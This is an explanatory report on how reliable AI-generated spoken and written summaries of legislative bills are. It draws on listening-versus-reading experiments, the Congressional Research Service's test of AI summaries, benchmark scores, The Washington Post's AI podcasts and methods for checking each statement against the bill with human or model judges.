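Anderl and colleagues found the same pattern in both of their experiments. People who heard the answers were worse at telling accurate ones from partly inaccurate ones than people who read them on a static page. Each inaccurate answer contained two to four errors, some of them contradictions that a listener could have caught without knowing the subject. For example, one answer recommended making loud noises near a wolf so that it wouldn't notice you. People who read a chatbot's typed answers also did worse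 than those who read the static page, though the difference was significant only in the second experiment. This suggests that conversational delivery causes part of the problem. Listeners reported about as much mental effort as readers, so someone who misses errors in a recording may feel just as attentive as someone reading.

Credibility ratings are an indirect measure, because a person can notice an error and still rate the whole answer fairly high. Geipel and Keysar (2022), in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, measured detection directly. They asked trivia questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" and told participants that some questions might be flawed. Many people answer "two", even though Noah built the ark. Other experiments used riddles with a tempting wrong answer (if you pass the person in second place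 in a race, you are now second, not first) and logical arguments. Half of the arguments had a believable conclusion that didn't follow from the premises, and half had an unbelievable one that did. The table shows how often people got these right, along with their scores on ordinary control questions.

| Task | Read | Heard | Control questions, read | Control questions, heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
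| Spotting a false premise | 53% | 43% | 81% | 80% |
| Riddles | 35% | 25% | 88% | 87% |
| Riddles, with each written phrase disappearing | 47% | 37% | 88% | 87% |
| Judging logical arguments | 60% | 54% | none | none |

The control questions show that the listeners heard and understood the material well enough. They did worse than the readers only when the obvious answer was wrong. Being unable to look back doesn't fully explain this, because readers whose text disappeared couldn't look back either and still did better than the listeners. Readers who saw the whole riddle at once did better again, at 54%. Geipel and Keysar conclude that speech encourages intuitive thinking and writing encourages analytic thinking, perhaps because people learn to read through formal teaching and use writing in more formal settings. They found a similar gap with riddles in Chinese.

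The results have two weaknesses. In the trivia experiment, the gap appeared only among people who did the spoken questions first. Geipel and Keysar think that reading first had put the others in an analytic frame of mind. The gap for logical arguments was small and barely significant. Still, the experiments together make a good case that listeners miss some errors they have the knowledge to catch.

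Podcast-style summaries may be especially prone to this problem because the hosts keep asking each other questions. If one asks, "So how do patients get money out of the fund?", the question assumes that the bill creates a fund, just as the trivia question assumes that Moses had an ark. The listener focuses on the answer. The University of Exeter's *People respond more intuitively to spoken language and more analytically when reading* suggests that a legal brief might not have the same impact when heard as when read, but the researchers did not test one.

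People don't catch errors very well when reading either. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 96 online workers read answers to ten questions, some with planted errors. One answer recommended a region of Spain for its Malbec, which the region doesn't produce. The errors' influence on how correct the workers thought the answers were was too weak to count as even a small effect. Removing the source, or replacing it with one that didn't support the answer, made no difference to the workers' confidence, although they were free to open the links.

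A written summary makes checking possible, but people still have to do it. The listening experiments also show that people are somewhat worse at catching errors unaided when they hear a summary read aloud.

The gap may be larger outside the laboratory. Geipel and Keysar cite research in which people's minds wandered more when they listened to stories than when they read them. The participants in all these experiments had no other task, while a legislator listening in the car also has to drive. Experiments comparing drivers with people at a desk would help show how much this matters for spoken summaries.

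### Why omissions go unheard

A listener who has not read the bill cannot tell from the audio that something is missing. The clinic bill bars patients from suing, but the script never mentions lawsuits, so the listener has no statement to remember or check. Perfect attention and memory would not help, because a recording that covers seven of the bill's twelve provisions sounds as complete as one that covers them all. People who have already read the bill are best placed to notice the gap, but they have little need of the summary.

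Reading a written summary more carefully won't reveal what it leaves out either, but a reader can at least check it against the bill, provision by provision.

People can notice missing information if they expected to get it. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* tested this by withholding a restaurant's grade from people deciding whether to eat there. Those who heard a conversation were more likely to mention the missing grade than those who saw a Yelp-style listing, and they were even more likely to mention it if the conversation included a pause. This is a point in favor of the podcast format, since a conversation can make some gaps more obvious than a list does.

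But these participants could expect a restaurant to have a grade. Similarly, a legislator expects a bill to have a start date and penalties, and might wonder why the hosts never gave them. Most listeners would have no reason to expect an exclusion for encrypted data, so they might not notice if the summary left it out. Synthetic speech is also unlikely to pause where a provision is missing.

In a separate study by Łajewska and colleagues, 27 workers noticed when an answer covered only one point of view, such as an account of Watergate's effect on President Nixon's legacy that left out the later recovery of his reputation. The questionnaire included direct questions about diversity and balance, which helped them. A legislator who checks a spoken summary for balance may well notice that the hosts only praised the bill, but that wouldn't reveal which provisions they left out. A summary can also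 present both sides of a debate and still omit the bill's expiry date.

### How much expertise helps

Expertise should help more with inventions than with omissions, because an invented claim can conflict with something the listener knows. A legislator who has worked on data breaches for years may be surprised enough by an invented compensation fund to look it up, and a budget analyst who hears that the bill "spends" $12 million may ask whether it appropriates the money or only authorizes it. Experts should also find speech easier to follow. Chen and colleagues explain that a mathematician can treat an equation as a single familiar item, while a beginner has to keep track of its many parts, so the mathematician has more working memory free. Similarly, someone who has worked on several breach bills may be able to think about the word "encouraged" while a newcomer is still working out what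 counts as a breach.

When a summary omits a provision, an expert listening to it has no false statement to notice. Experts know what bills of a given type usually contain, so they can ask about a standard provision that wasn't mentioned, such as an exemption for small clinics. This doesn't work for unusual provisions, which may be the ones a legislator most needs to hear about.

Knowledge also may not protect people from plausible errors. Many people who answer "two" to the Moses question know that Noah, not Moses, took the animals on the ark. In Łajewska and colleagues' experiments, workers who said they were familiar with a topic were no better at judging the answers, although people who feel familiar with a topic may be far from expert in it.

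*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) shows that people readily accept an error that matches what they already think. When written AI answers came without sources or explanations, people agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and only 67% of the right ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so this doesn't mean that people generally prefer false answers.

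Errors in summaries of bills can be especially hard for experts to catch, because experts mostly know current law, which a bill is meant to change. Suppose the hosts said that clinics must keep records for 30 days, which is the current rule, instead of the 90 days in the bill. An expert would recognize the number and might therefore be more inclined to believe it than a newcomer, who would have no opinion about it.

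## How often AI summaries of bills fail when experts check them

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) had six AI products summarize about 1,000 bills, and less than 3% of the summaries met its standards, according to FedScoop. CRS director Karen Donfried gave this figure to a House committee on June 25, 2026. But models released in 2026 score close to 90% on benchmark tests of summarizing legal documents. Both results can be right because CRS checked whether each summary was good enough to publish, while the tests measured how good the summaries were on average.

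### The Congressional Research Service test

CRS writes the official bill summaries on Congress.gov. Only twelve analysts do this work, according to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*, so thousands of bills get a summary late or not at all. The Library of Congress, which includes CRS, was experimenting with automatic summaries in October 2023, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023). In 2024 the committee twice urged the Library and CRS to prioritize this use of AI.

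In January 2024 the news organization Politico announced AI-generated bill summaries for its subscribers. The Congressional Research Service checked some examples, and Robert Newlen, then its interim director, told a House panel in March that they "did not pass the test". FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries* also quotes him on a plan to develop five models to summarize bills.

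In the test that Donfried described two years later, CRS employees reviewed 3,000 summaries for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, and fewer than 90 met the standards. Six products summarizing 1,000 bills each would have produced 6,000 summaries, so either each product handled only some of the bills or the employees reviewed only some of the output. CRS does not appear to have published results for each product. If each product wrote 500 of the 3,000 summaries, even one that wrote all the passing summaries would have had a pass rate below 18%.

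CRS does not appear to have named the products or said which standards the summaries failed to meet. A summary that invented a tax and one that was merely incoherent would both count as failures. It isn't clear whether the reviewers knew that AI wrote the summaries, and they may have judged them more harshly if they did.

There is good reason to think that today's models would do better than the older ones CRS tested. FedScoop reported that the testing took two years, but according to First Branch Forecast, Donfried's written testimony placed it in fiscal year 2024, which ended that September. CRS also used the free versions of popular products, and AI companies tend to keep their best models for paying customers.

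The other reason is that the products may not have had the documents they needed. Donfried explained that a CRS summary has to cover how a bill would change existing law as well as what the bill does. That is hard to do from the bill alone, as Plural Policy found in 2023. If CRS gave the products only the bills, many of the failures may reflect the missing laws more than the models' ability to summarize. The House already has software, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a bill would change the text of current law, and giving its output to a model would be an obvious thing to try.

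After the test, CRS turned to using AI for smaller steps in the work. In hearing excerpts published by the Committee on House Administration, Donfried gives the example of identifying which bills are about to reach the House floor, so that analysts can summarize those first. This makes sense for CRS, but it still leaves some bills without an official summary. Legislators have the most reason to generate spoken summaries of those bills, and the results could be poor. An aide who wants to check one has to work from the bill itself.

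### Benchmark scores

BillSum, a public dataset for testing automatic summaries, contains 22,218 bills from the US Congress and 1,237 from California, each with a human-written reference summary. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) wrote the federal summaries, and the California legislature's lawyers wrote the others. Automatic summaries of federal bills are therefore compared with the same kind of summary that CRS wanted from the products in its test. BillSum includes only bills of 5,000 to 20,000 characters, roughly two to seven printed pages, so it can't be used to test how well models summarize a long budget bill.

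Researchers have usually scored BillSum summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. This is cheap but crude. Suppose the reference for the clinic bill is "Clinics shall report data breaches within 72 hours", and two models each change one word:

- "Clinics must report data breaches within 72 hours" is correct and shares seven of the eight words.
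- "Clinics may report data breaches within 72 hours" turns the duty into a choice and also shares seven of the eight words.

Both score 88% for shared words. A correct paraphrase, such as "clinics have three days to tell the agency about a breach", would score much lower.

A model judge can avoid this problem by comparing meanings. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) used one in *Thomson* to grade summaries for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and hallucination (made-up content). Their tests include BillSum. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research software, made the Thomson family of models by further training Alibaba's Qwen models. The table shows some of the results, with scores on a separate test of understanding contracts for comparison.

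| Model | Legal summarization | Understanding contracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thomson 1.0 Large | 90.0 | 71.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 90.0 | 73.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.4 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.1 | 68.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.3 | 74.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.7 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 82.5 | 68.4 |

The scores are for legal summarization as a whole, so they don't show how well each model summarized bills. They also don't separate strong models from weak ones very well. Gemma 4 31B, a small model, scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which beat every other model in the table on Chen and colleagues' overall average. Small models may be that good at summarizing law, but it seems at least as likely that the test is too easy or rewards a certain style.

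The best summarizers also weren't the best at understanding contracts. Kimi K3 had the highest contract score in the table but ranked sixth in summarization, while DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked fourth in summarization and last on contracts. The two tests use different scales, so the gap between 90 and 71 means little by itself. The difference in ranking is more worrying, because careful reading of legal language should help with both tasks.

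The test's reference summaries could easily be in the models' training data too, because BillSum has been public since 2019 and CRS publishes its summaries online. A newly introduced bill has no published summary for a model to have learned from.

### How a high score and a tiny pass rate can both be true

A benchmark average gives partial credit, while a pass rate does not. Suppose a summary contains 20 statements, each has a 95% chance of being right, and an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely. The chance that the whole summary is free of errors is:

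0.95 × 0.95 × … (20 times) = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

A model that gets 95% of its statements right would therefore make at least one error in almost two-thirds of its summaries. The same formula can be run backward to find the accuracy that would produce a 3% pass rate:

accuracy per statement = 0.03^(1/20) ≈ 84%

The next table shows the share of summaries without errors at different levels of accuracy. The last column is closer to a spoken summary. A 12-minute recording has roughly 120 sentences, so if half of them make a statement about the bill, the recording contains about 60 statements.

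| Accuracy per statement | 10 statements | 20 statements | 60 statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84% | 17% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Even at 99% accuracy, nearly half of the 12-minute recordings would contain an error. A shorter recording would be less likely to contain one, but it would have to leave out more of the bill.

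The 84% is an illustration, and the real accuracy of the summaries in the CRS test could be higher or lower. It could be higher because a summary can fail without containing a false statement, for instance by omitting a provision or using slanted language. If the four standards were independent, a summary with a 42% chance of meeting each one would have only a 3% chance of meeting all four.

The real accuracy could be lower if errors cluster in certain bills. For example, the models might get everything right in the simplest 3% of bills but only half of the statements right in each of the others. The pass rate would again be 3%, but the accuracy per statement would be about 52%.

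An average over several criteria can also hide a serious error. Suppose a judge grades a summary of the clinic bill at 100 for clarity, 100 for conciseness, 90 for completeness, 80 for accuracy and 70 for avoiding made-up content. The average is 88, about what Claude Opus 4.8 scored. Yet the summary might describe a compensation fund that the bill doesn't create. The average scores that Dutta and colleagues found for podcast scripts could hide similar errors.

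A low pass rate can also make summaries look more dangerous than they are, because many errors are minor. Suppose only one error in five would change a legislator's view of a bill. At 84% accuracy, each statement then has a 3.2% chance of containing a serious error, and about 52% of 20-statement summaries would have none. So a 3% pass rate could mean that about half of the summaries were good enough for a legislator's first look at a bill, or that almost none were. CRS could help settle this by publishing why the summaries failed.

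### The Washington Post's AI podcasts

The closest thing to a test of spoken bill summaries comes from The Washington Post, which on December 10, 2025, announced "Your Personal Podcast", a feature of its mobile app in which AI hosts discuss the news. Users choose the topics, length and hosts, who say "um" and pause like human podcasters.

The Post tested the scripts in three rounds before the launch, and between 68% and 84% failed, according to an internal review reported by Tani (2025) in *‘Iterate through’*. Testers in the newsroom judged each script publishable or not publishable. The Post wanted to collect as many problems as possible and told testers to fail a script when in doubt, so the results probably overstate how many scripts had serious errors. Still, the review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing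 more risk".

By the same arithmetic as before, a 20-statement script would fail 68% to 84% of the time if each statement had a 91% to 94% chance of being acceptable. Most of the statements a listener heard could therefore have been acceptable even though most scripts failed.

*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that staff found problems within two days of the podcasts' launch. Some were mispronunciations. In more serious cases, the podcasts invented quotes, attributed real ones to the wrong person, or added commentary, such as presenting a source's opinion as the newspaper's position.

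A podcast about a bill could easily repeat that last mistake. If a legislator's aide uploads a bill with its sponsor's press release, the hosts might present the sponsor's promise that the bill "will cut rents" as something the bill requires. A checker who looked for support anywhere in the uploaded documents would find the promise in the press release and might miss the error.

The Post released the podcasts despite the test results. Its product team recommended launching them with a label warning of possible errors, and planned to work with the newsroom to fix the remaining problems. An editor wrote in an internal chat, "If we were serious we would pull this tool immediately." A spokesperson replied that the product was in beta, a public trial, and that only successful products would get a full launch. It was still in beta when Tani reported on the tests on December 14.

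These results only partly apply to bills. News articles are written in plain prose and rarely depend on the wording of another document, so bills are probably harder to turn into a script. But the Post's testers were deciding what a newspaper could publish, and a legislator may accept a rougher script for private use. The models tested are also a year old.

### Comparing AI with people

People make mistakes in summaries too, but CRS does not appear to have published a pass rate for its analysts' first drafts. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the failure rate was due to the models and how much to the strictness of the reviewers. If 90% of the analysts' drafts would pass, the AI summaries were far behind, but if only 10% would, almost any summary may need editing to meet the standard. CRS could find out by mixing some analysts' drafts in with the AI summaries and not telling the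 reviewers who wrote which.

BillSum can't provide this comparison because it uses the human summaries as the correct answers. If a CRS analyst leaves out an expiry date, a model that includes it may score lower because the date isn't in the reference summary.

No one seems to have measured how often human-written bill summaries contain errors or omissions. The closest comparison comes from medicine, where Peters and Chin-Yee found overly broad conclusions far less often in experts' summaries than in AI ones. This suggests that human experts can largely avoid at least one common error, but the finding does not cover omissions.

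Some people who want Congress to modernize think CRS asks too much of AI. Newlen, by then the acting Librarian of Congress, told House appropriators in March 2026 that CRS could not risk a single hallucination or bad citation. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, responded that no AI system can meet a standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing", and that expensive tools will go unused if CRS insists on it. Wilson works for POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI. First Branch Forecast similarly argues that, with other CRS tools, staff can draw their own conclusions from imperfect information if they know how reliable it is.

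Donfried answered that accuracy is part of what CRS promises Congress. When a deadline is too short for a full memo, CRS covers less rather than sacrifice accuracy. It asks what the legislator most urgently needs to know and answers that instead, according to excerpts from the Committee on House Administration.

A strict standard makes sense for summaries on Congress.gov, where readers trust the text because a nonpartisan agency published it, and an error may reach thousands of them. A legislator deciding whether a bill deserves an hour of staff time can accept more errors, as long as someone reads the bill before the vote. Wilson's argument is stronger for this second use. It explains the CRS result less well, because a pass rate below 3% is too low to count as a near miss.

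Imperfect summaries could still help CRS as drafts. At a 3% pass rate, an analyst would have to review about 33 summaries to find one that could go online unchanged. But at 84% accuracy, a 20-statement draft contains about three errors, and fixing them might be faster than writing a summary from scratch. That depends on how quickly the analyst can find the errors and whether the draft also leaves things out.

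AI summaries don't always get a careful review. In June 2026, an amendment summary from the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it, FedScoop reported. Claude is Anthropic's chatbot. The summary may have been accurate, but if nobody noticed those two words, probably nobody compared it closely with the amendment.

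### Tests of newer models

No other legislature seems to have published a test as large as the one at CRS. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, from the research organization RAND, describes a related test in which AI systems sorted claims about policy into six categories of truthfulness. The categories helped to separate unsupported assertions from partial inaccuracies and conflicts of opinion. The systems were right 48% to 54% of the time, well above the roughly 17% expected from guessing among six equally common categories. However, the test used the systems in their basic configurations, and sorting claims is a different task from writing a summary, so the result is a weak guide to how often a summary would fail.

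CRS plans to run a better test in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. The evaluation will take 12 months, according to Legis1, a political news and data service. Models have improved so much since 2024 that a pass rate well above 3% would not be surprising, particularly if CRS uses the paid versions and supplies the laws that each bill amends.

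AI changes enough in twelve months that newer models may have replaced the tested ones by the time CRS reports. A breakdown of the errors would stay useful for longer than the pass rate. If most of the failures were omissions, for example, an aide with ten minutes to check a summary would do better to start from the bill than from the script.

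## Checking each statement against the bill

An aide can find the false statements in a spoken summary by checking each statement in the script against the bill. This measures the summary's faithfulness but not its coverage, so finding omissions takes a separate check that starts from the bill.

### The procedure

1. Get the script, or transcribe the recording if the software doesn't provide one. Transcription adds mistakes of its own, such as "Lake and Riley Act", so replay the audio before blaming the hosts for a wrong name or number.
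2. Split each turn into statements about the bill. Skip greetings and jokes, but include anything that a question takes for granted, such as the fund in "So how do patients get money out of the fund?" A "so" or "which means" that links two facts can be a statement too.
3. Find the provision that each statement describes and note its section number. If the provision amends another law, look up that law as well.
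4. Compare the statement with the provision on six points: who has to act, the binding word ("shall", "may" or "may not"), the action, any threshold, any exception, and the date.
5. Record a verdict.

A statement can be supported in full, softened, overstated, invented or contradicted. It is contradicted when the bill has a rule on the point but the statement gets the actor, number, date or outcome wrong.

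The table applies this to the eight statements in the script about the clinic bill.

| Statement in the script | Provision | What differs | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinics are "encouraged" to report within 72 hours | 1 | Binding word: the bill has "shall" | Softened |
| The bill covers every clinic | 2 | Exception: clinics with under 10 staff | Overstated |
| Fines reach $5,000 a day | 3 | Nothing | Supported |
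| The agency can audit | 4 | Nothing | Supported |
| Clinics keep records for 90 days, not 30 | 7 | Nothing, once the aide has read the record-keeping law | Supported |
| The bill spends $12 million | 8 | Action: the bill only authorizes the money | Overstated |
| It starts in January 2028 | 11 | Nothing | Supported |
| A fund compensates patients | None | No matching provision | Invented |

The bill supports four of the eight statements, so the script's faithfulness is 50%. None of the eight is rated "contradicted", but "patients can sue their clinic" would be, because the bill bars private lawsuits. Strictly speaking, the bill contradicts "every clinic", but "overstated" is the more useful verdict because it shows the legislator which way the script is wrong.

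"Invented" is the hardest verdict to reach. The aide can confirm from a single line of the bill that reporting is a duty, but has to search the whole bill to show that it creates no compensation fund, including under another name such as "restitution" or "relief account".

A statement can count as "supported" without being legally identical to the bill. For *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators compared simplified legal sentences with the originals, and most were so reluctant to call two sentences equivalent that the researchers softened the wording of their scale. For a legislator's purposes, "the agency can audit" is close enough to "the agency may audit clinics".

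A section number alone is weak evidence that the bill supports a statement. Taranukhin and Shwartz label a source "partial support" if it backs only a narrower claim, and "no address" if it is on topic but doesn't cover the point. In their small pilot with hand-written answers, partial support was common even though the answers cited real, relevant rules.

At two minutes per statement, checking all of the roughly 60 statements in a 12-minute recording would take two hours. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest concentrating on claims that could change what the user does. For a legislator, these are the statements that, if false, would affect a vote, an amendment or a question to the sponsor.

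### How finely to split a statement

Suppose a script correctly states that "clinics with ten or more staff must report data breaches within 72 hours". A checker who splits this into the smallest possible facts gets "clinics must report data breaches", which omits the staff threshold and so gets marked as an overstatement even though the script is correct. Checking the sentence whole avoids this false alarm, but then one wrong number means the entire sentence is marked wrong, without showing where the error is.

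Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, propose a compromise. Their software extracts a core fact and attaches each condition to it as a separate "qualifier":

- Core: clinics must report data breaches
- Qualifier: with ten or more staff
- Qualifier: within 72 hours

The core counts as one unit, as does each qualifier, and the score is the share of units that are supported. Liu and colleagues tested this method on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, using five models to check them. With every model, the method's scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of two other methods. With the largest Qwen model, for example, the average error was 0.082, compared with 0.085 and 0.090 for the other methods.

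This is a good way to locate an error in a statement, but the partial credit is misleading. If the script gave the deadline as 72 days, two of the three units would still be right and the statement would score 67%, even though a legislator who believed it would be wrong about the deadline by more than two months.

### A test on podcast scripts

Dutta and colleagues automated a version of this check. They had five models convert 1,500 documents into conversations between a host who asks questions and an expert who answers. The documents were 2 to 50 pages long, with 300 from each of five fields: academic, legal, policy, financial and medical. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, then graded how well the document supported each whole turn of the conversation, instead of each statement.

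On the scale that the study also gave to human graders, a 5 means that the document explicitly supports every claim in the turn, and a 3 means that the turn mixes supported and unsupported claims. A 1 means that it contradicts the document or has nothing to do with it. The script's score is the average over its turns:

score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) ÷ m

Here r₁ is the grade of the first turn and m is the number of turns.

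GPT-4o gave its own scripts the highest average score, 3.89, followed by Qwen2.5-32B's at 3.75. Because a model might rate its own writing too highly, Dutta and colleagues repeated part of the grading with Qwen2.5-72B, which also rated GPT-4o's scripts above its own.

The judge also gave each script one grade for coverage. Scripts of policy documents were the most faithful, but scripts of medical documents had the highest average coverage, at 4.13. Scripts of academic papers were the least faithful, while scripts of legal documents had the lowest average coverage, at 3.67. Llama 3.3 70B was about as faithful as Qwen2.5-72B, but its coverage averaged only 2.75, compared with 4.37 for Qwen2.5-72B.

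To test the judge, ten students graded 328 turns from 30 of the documents. The table shows how closely two automatic measures correlated with the students' faithfulness grades, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The word-overlap measure shown is the best of those tested.

| Documents | GPT-4o as judge | Word overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academic | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Legal | 0.61 | 0.48 |
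| Financial | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Policy | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Medical | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.43 |

The judge was clearly better than counting words, but its correlation of 0.61 with the human grades means that it accounts for only about 37% of their variation (0.61² ≈ 0.37). That is good enough to compare models over hundreds of scripts, but not to approve a single turn about a particular bill.

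The study is the most direct evidence on podcast scripts, but its legal documents were Indian court judgments, not bills. Its models are also old, and Dutta and colleagues worked only with text, so they did not test whether the audio changed anything.

### Why an average hides a grave error

Suppose two scripts about the clinic bill have 30 turns each. In the first, 29 turns score 5, and the turn with the invented compensation fund scores 1. In the second, every turn scores 4 because the hosts keep adding harmless background.

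- With the invented fund: (29 × 5 + 1) ÷ 30 ≈ 4.87
- With harmless background: (30 × 4) ÷ 30 = 4.00

The script that would mislead a legislator has the higher average grade, and in a longer script the invented statement would lower the average even less. Comparing the lowest grades ranks the two scripts correctly, because the misleading script's lowest grade is 1 and the other's is 4.

People too seem to judge a summary by the average of its sentences rather than by its worst one, even though in principle one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, used four collections of summaries that people had labeled faithful or unfaithful as a whole. They had five model judges grade each sentence, and compared the human labels with each summary's average grade and with its lowest. In two collections, the human labels followed the average more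 closely for all five judges. In the other two, the labels followed the average more closely for three of the five.

Zhang and colleagues also reviewed some of the summaries that people had called faithful even though all five judges had flagged the same sentence in each. The flagged sentence was unfaithful in 61 of 78 cases. An aide who listens to a whole recording and reports that it "seemed accurate" could easily miss such a sentence too, so it makes sense to record a verdict on each statement before judging the summary.

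Using only the lowest grade means that a single false alarm fails the whole script. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of correct statements, a flawless script with 60 statements has a 5% chance of passing (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). A list of the flagged statements is more useful than either number, since the aide can check each flag and dismiss the false ones.

### Other automatic checks

*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes several ways to test automatically whether a source supports a statement. The table shows how each might handle the script's statement that clinics are "encouraged" to report data breaches within 72 hours.

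| Method | How it works | Likely result for "encouraged" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word overlap | Counts words shared with the source | High score, since most of the words match |
| Embeddings | Turns both texts into lists of numbers and measures how close they are | High score, since the subject is the same |
| Question answering | Writes questions and compares the answers from each text | Passes "How soon?" but fails "Is reporting required?" |
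| Fact extraction | Compares facts such as "clinics – report – breaches" | Passes if the extracted fact omits the binding word |
| Entailment | A model decides whether the source implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither | Should fail |
| Model judge | A language model answers a question about support | Should fail, depending on the question |

Malin and colleagues found that language models were usually the evaluators that agreed best with people, but there are exceptions. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) tested ways of checking short AI-written hotel descriptions. An entailment model had a correlation of 0.67 with human judgments, compared with 0.63 for simple word overlap and only 0.08 for an older entailment model. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the choice of method.

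Word overlap probably works better for hotel descriptions because they are short and can reuse the source's words. Podcast hosts paraphrase much more, and results from Dutta and colleagues suggest that word counts are less reliable for podcasts.

Small fact-checking models are cheap to run, but *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that one of the best known, MiniCheck 7B, did substantially worse than larger general models on cases that required complex reasoning. Combining a definition, a duty and an exception from different parts of a bill probably requires that kind of reasoning.

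### Judges that flag too little

Models used as judges, like aides, are worse at detecting that something is absent than that it is wrong. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) built a test of 3,396 short claims, some true and some altered, about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. They gave each of seven models a full decision with one claim and asked it to label the claim supported, refuted or not found.

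The best model was right 97% of the time. But on average the models accepted 15.4% of the claims with no basis in the decision, and only 4.3% of those the decision refuted. The table shows how often they labeled each kind of altered claim correctly, with an invented example of a similar error in a bill summary.

| Change to the claim | Labeled correctly | Similar error in a bill summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
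| Condition altered | 97% | "Every clinic must report" |
| Outcome reversed | 96% | "Patients can sue" |
| Name swapped | 91% | The wrong agency does the audits |
| Dissent and majority confused | 86% | A sponsor's promise presented as part of the bill |
| Plausible detail added | 81% | "A fund compensates patients" |
| Undiscussed argument added | 80% | "The bill leaves hospitals for later" |
| Uncited precedent added | 72% | A reference to a law that the bill never mentions |

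If this carries over to bills, a judge will catch a dropped exemption more reliably than an invented fund. Individual models varied widely around the averages, though. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 49% of the claims with no basis, and Gemini 3 Flash accepted under 4%. Demir and Canbaz also used Gemini 3 Flash to collect the example claims they modeled the test on, and this may have given that model an advantage.

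Some of the hardest claims to check were true in law but missing from the decision. One described a case as "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", when the decision gave only the section number of the traffic law. Models often accepted the claim, apparently because their training had covered that section. They can make the same mistake with a bill that amends "section 12(b)", which is another reason to look up the section.

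Only 8 of the 3,396 claims were misjudged by all seven models, while 290 were misjudged by at least three. Running a second model from a different company is therefore a cheap way to catch more errors.

Another way to check a summary is to have model judges debate whether it is faithful. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, told half the judges to start from the position that a summary was faithful and the other half that it wasn't. The debates found more errors than asking for a verdict directly. Models could often explain what was wrong with a summary once they were told it was unfaithful, even if they had missed the error before.

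Koupaee and colleagues also found summaries that were faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. For example, a host might say that "clinics must report breaches and update their records within 90 days". If the bill's 90-day deadline applies only to updating records, the statement may be right, but the aide should still flag it because many listeners would think the deadline covers reporting too.

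### Judges that flag too much

A high catch rate doesn't show that a judge is useful, since a judge that flags everything catches every error but saves no time. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted errors in contracts and asked models whether each document contained a discrepancy. On one set of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught over 90% of the altered documents, but about half of its flags were false. Its overall accuracy was around 48%, no better than chance.

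The same model was right 90% of the time in Demir and Canbaz's test. The two tests differ in many ways, most obviously in that the model was asked about a whole document in one and a single claim in the other. A judge will probably do better checking one statement at a time than looking for anything wrong in a whole script.

Requiring the judge to explain each error also helps. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt in which the judge answers yes or no to whether one fact is consistent with the text and, if not, identifies what the fact claims and which detail is missing or wrong. An aide can check "the bill has 'shall', the script has 'encouraged'" in seconds, but can do little with "this may be inaccurate".

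When most statements are correct, many of the flags from even a fairly accurate judge will be false alarms. If a 60-statement script contains three invented statements, a judge performing at the average rates in Demir and Canbaz's test would catch about 2.5 of them and wrongly flag 2.2% of the 57 correct statements, or about 1.3. About a third of the flags would be false, which is manageable because there would be only about four flags to check.

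Judges also vary a lot in how often they flag errors. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) had five models look for hallucinations in 400 answers from two AI dental hygiene coaches. The share of a coach's answers that a judge flagged ranged from 3.5% to 39%. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 answers that no other judge did, while Granite-4.2-30B often didn't flag answers that at least two others had. Without an expert, the researchers couldn't tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol was too strict or the others were too lax.

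Some apparent false alarms turn out to be real errors. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims and reviewed 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though they avoided the planted claim. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, genuine error. Two others were labeling mistakes, and one was unclear. The sample is small, but it suggests checking a lone flag before dismissing it.

In the hotel study, however, GPT-4o flagged far too much, often for nonsensical reasons, and it and other models flagged even more when asked to be more lenient. OpenAI's o3-mini flagged very little, but it was usually right when it did.

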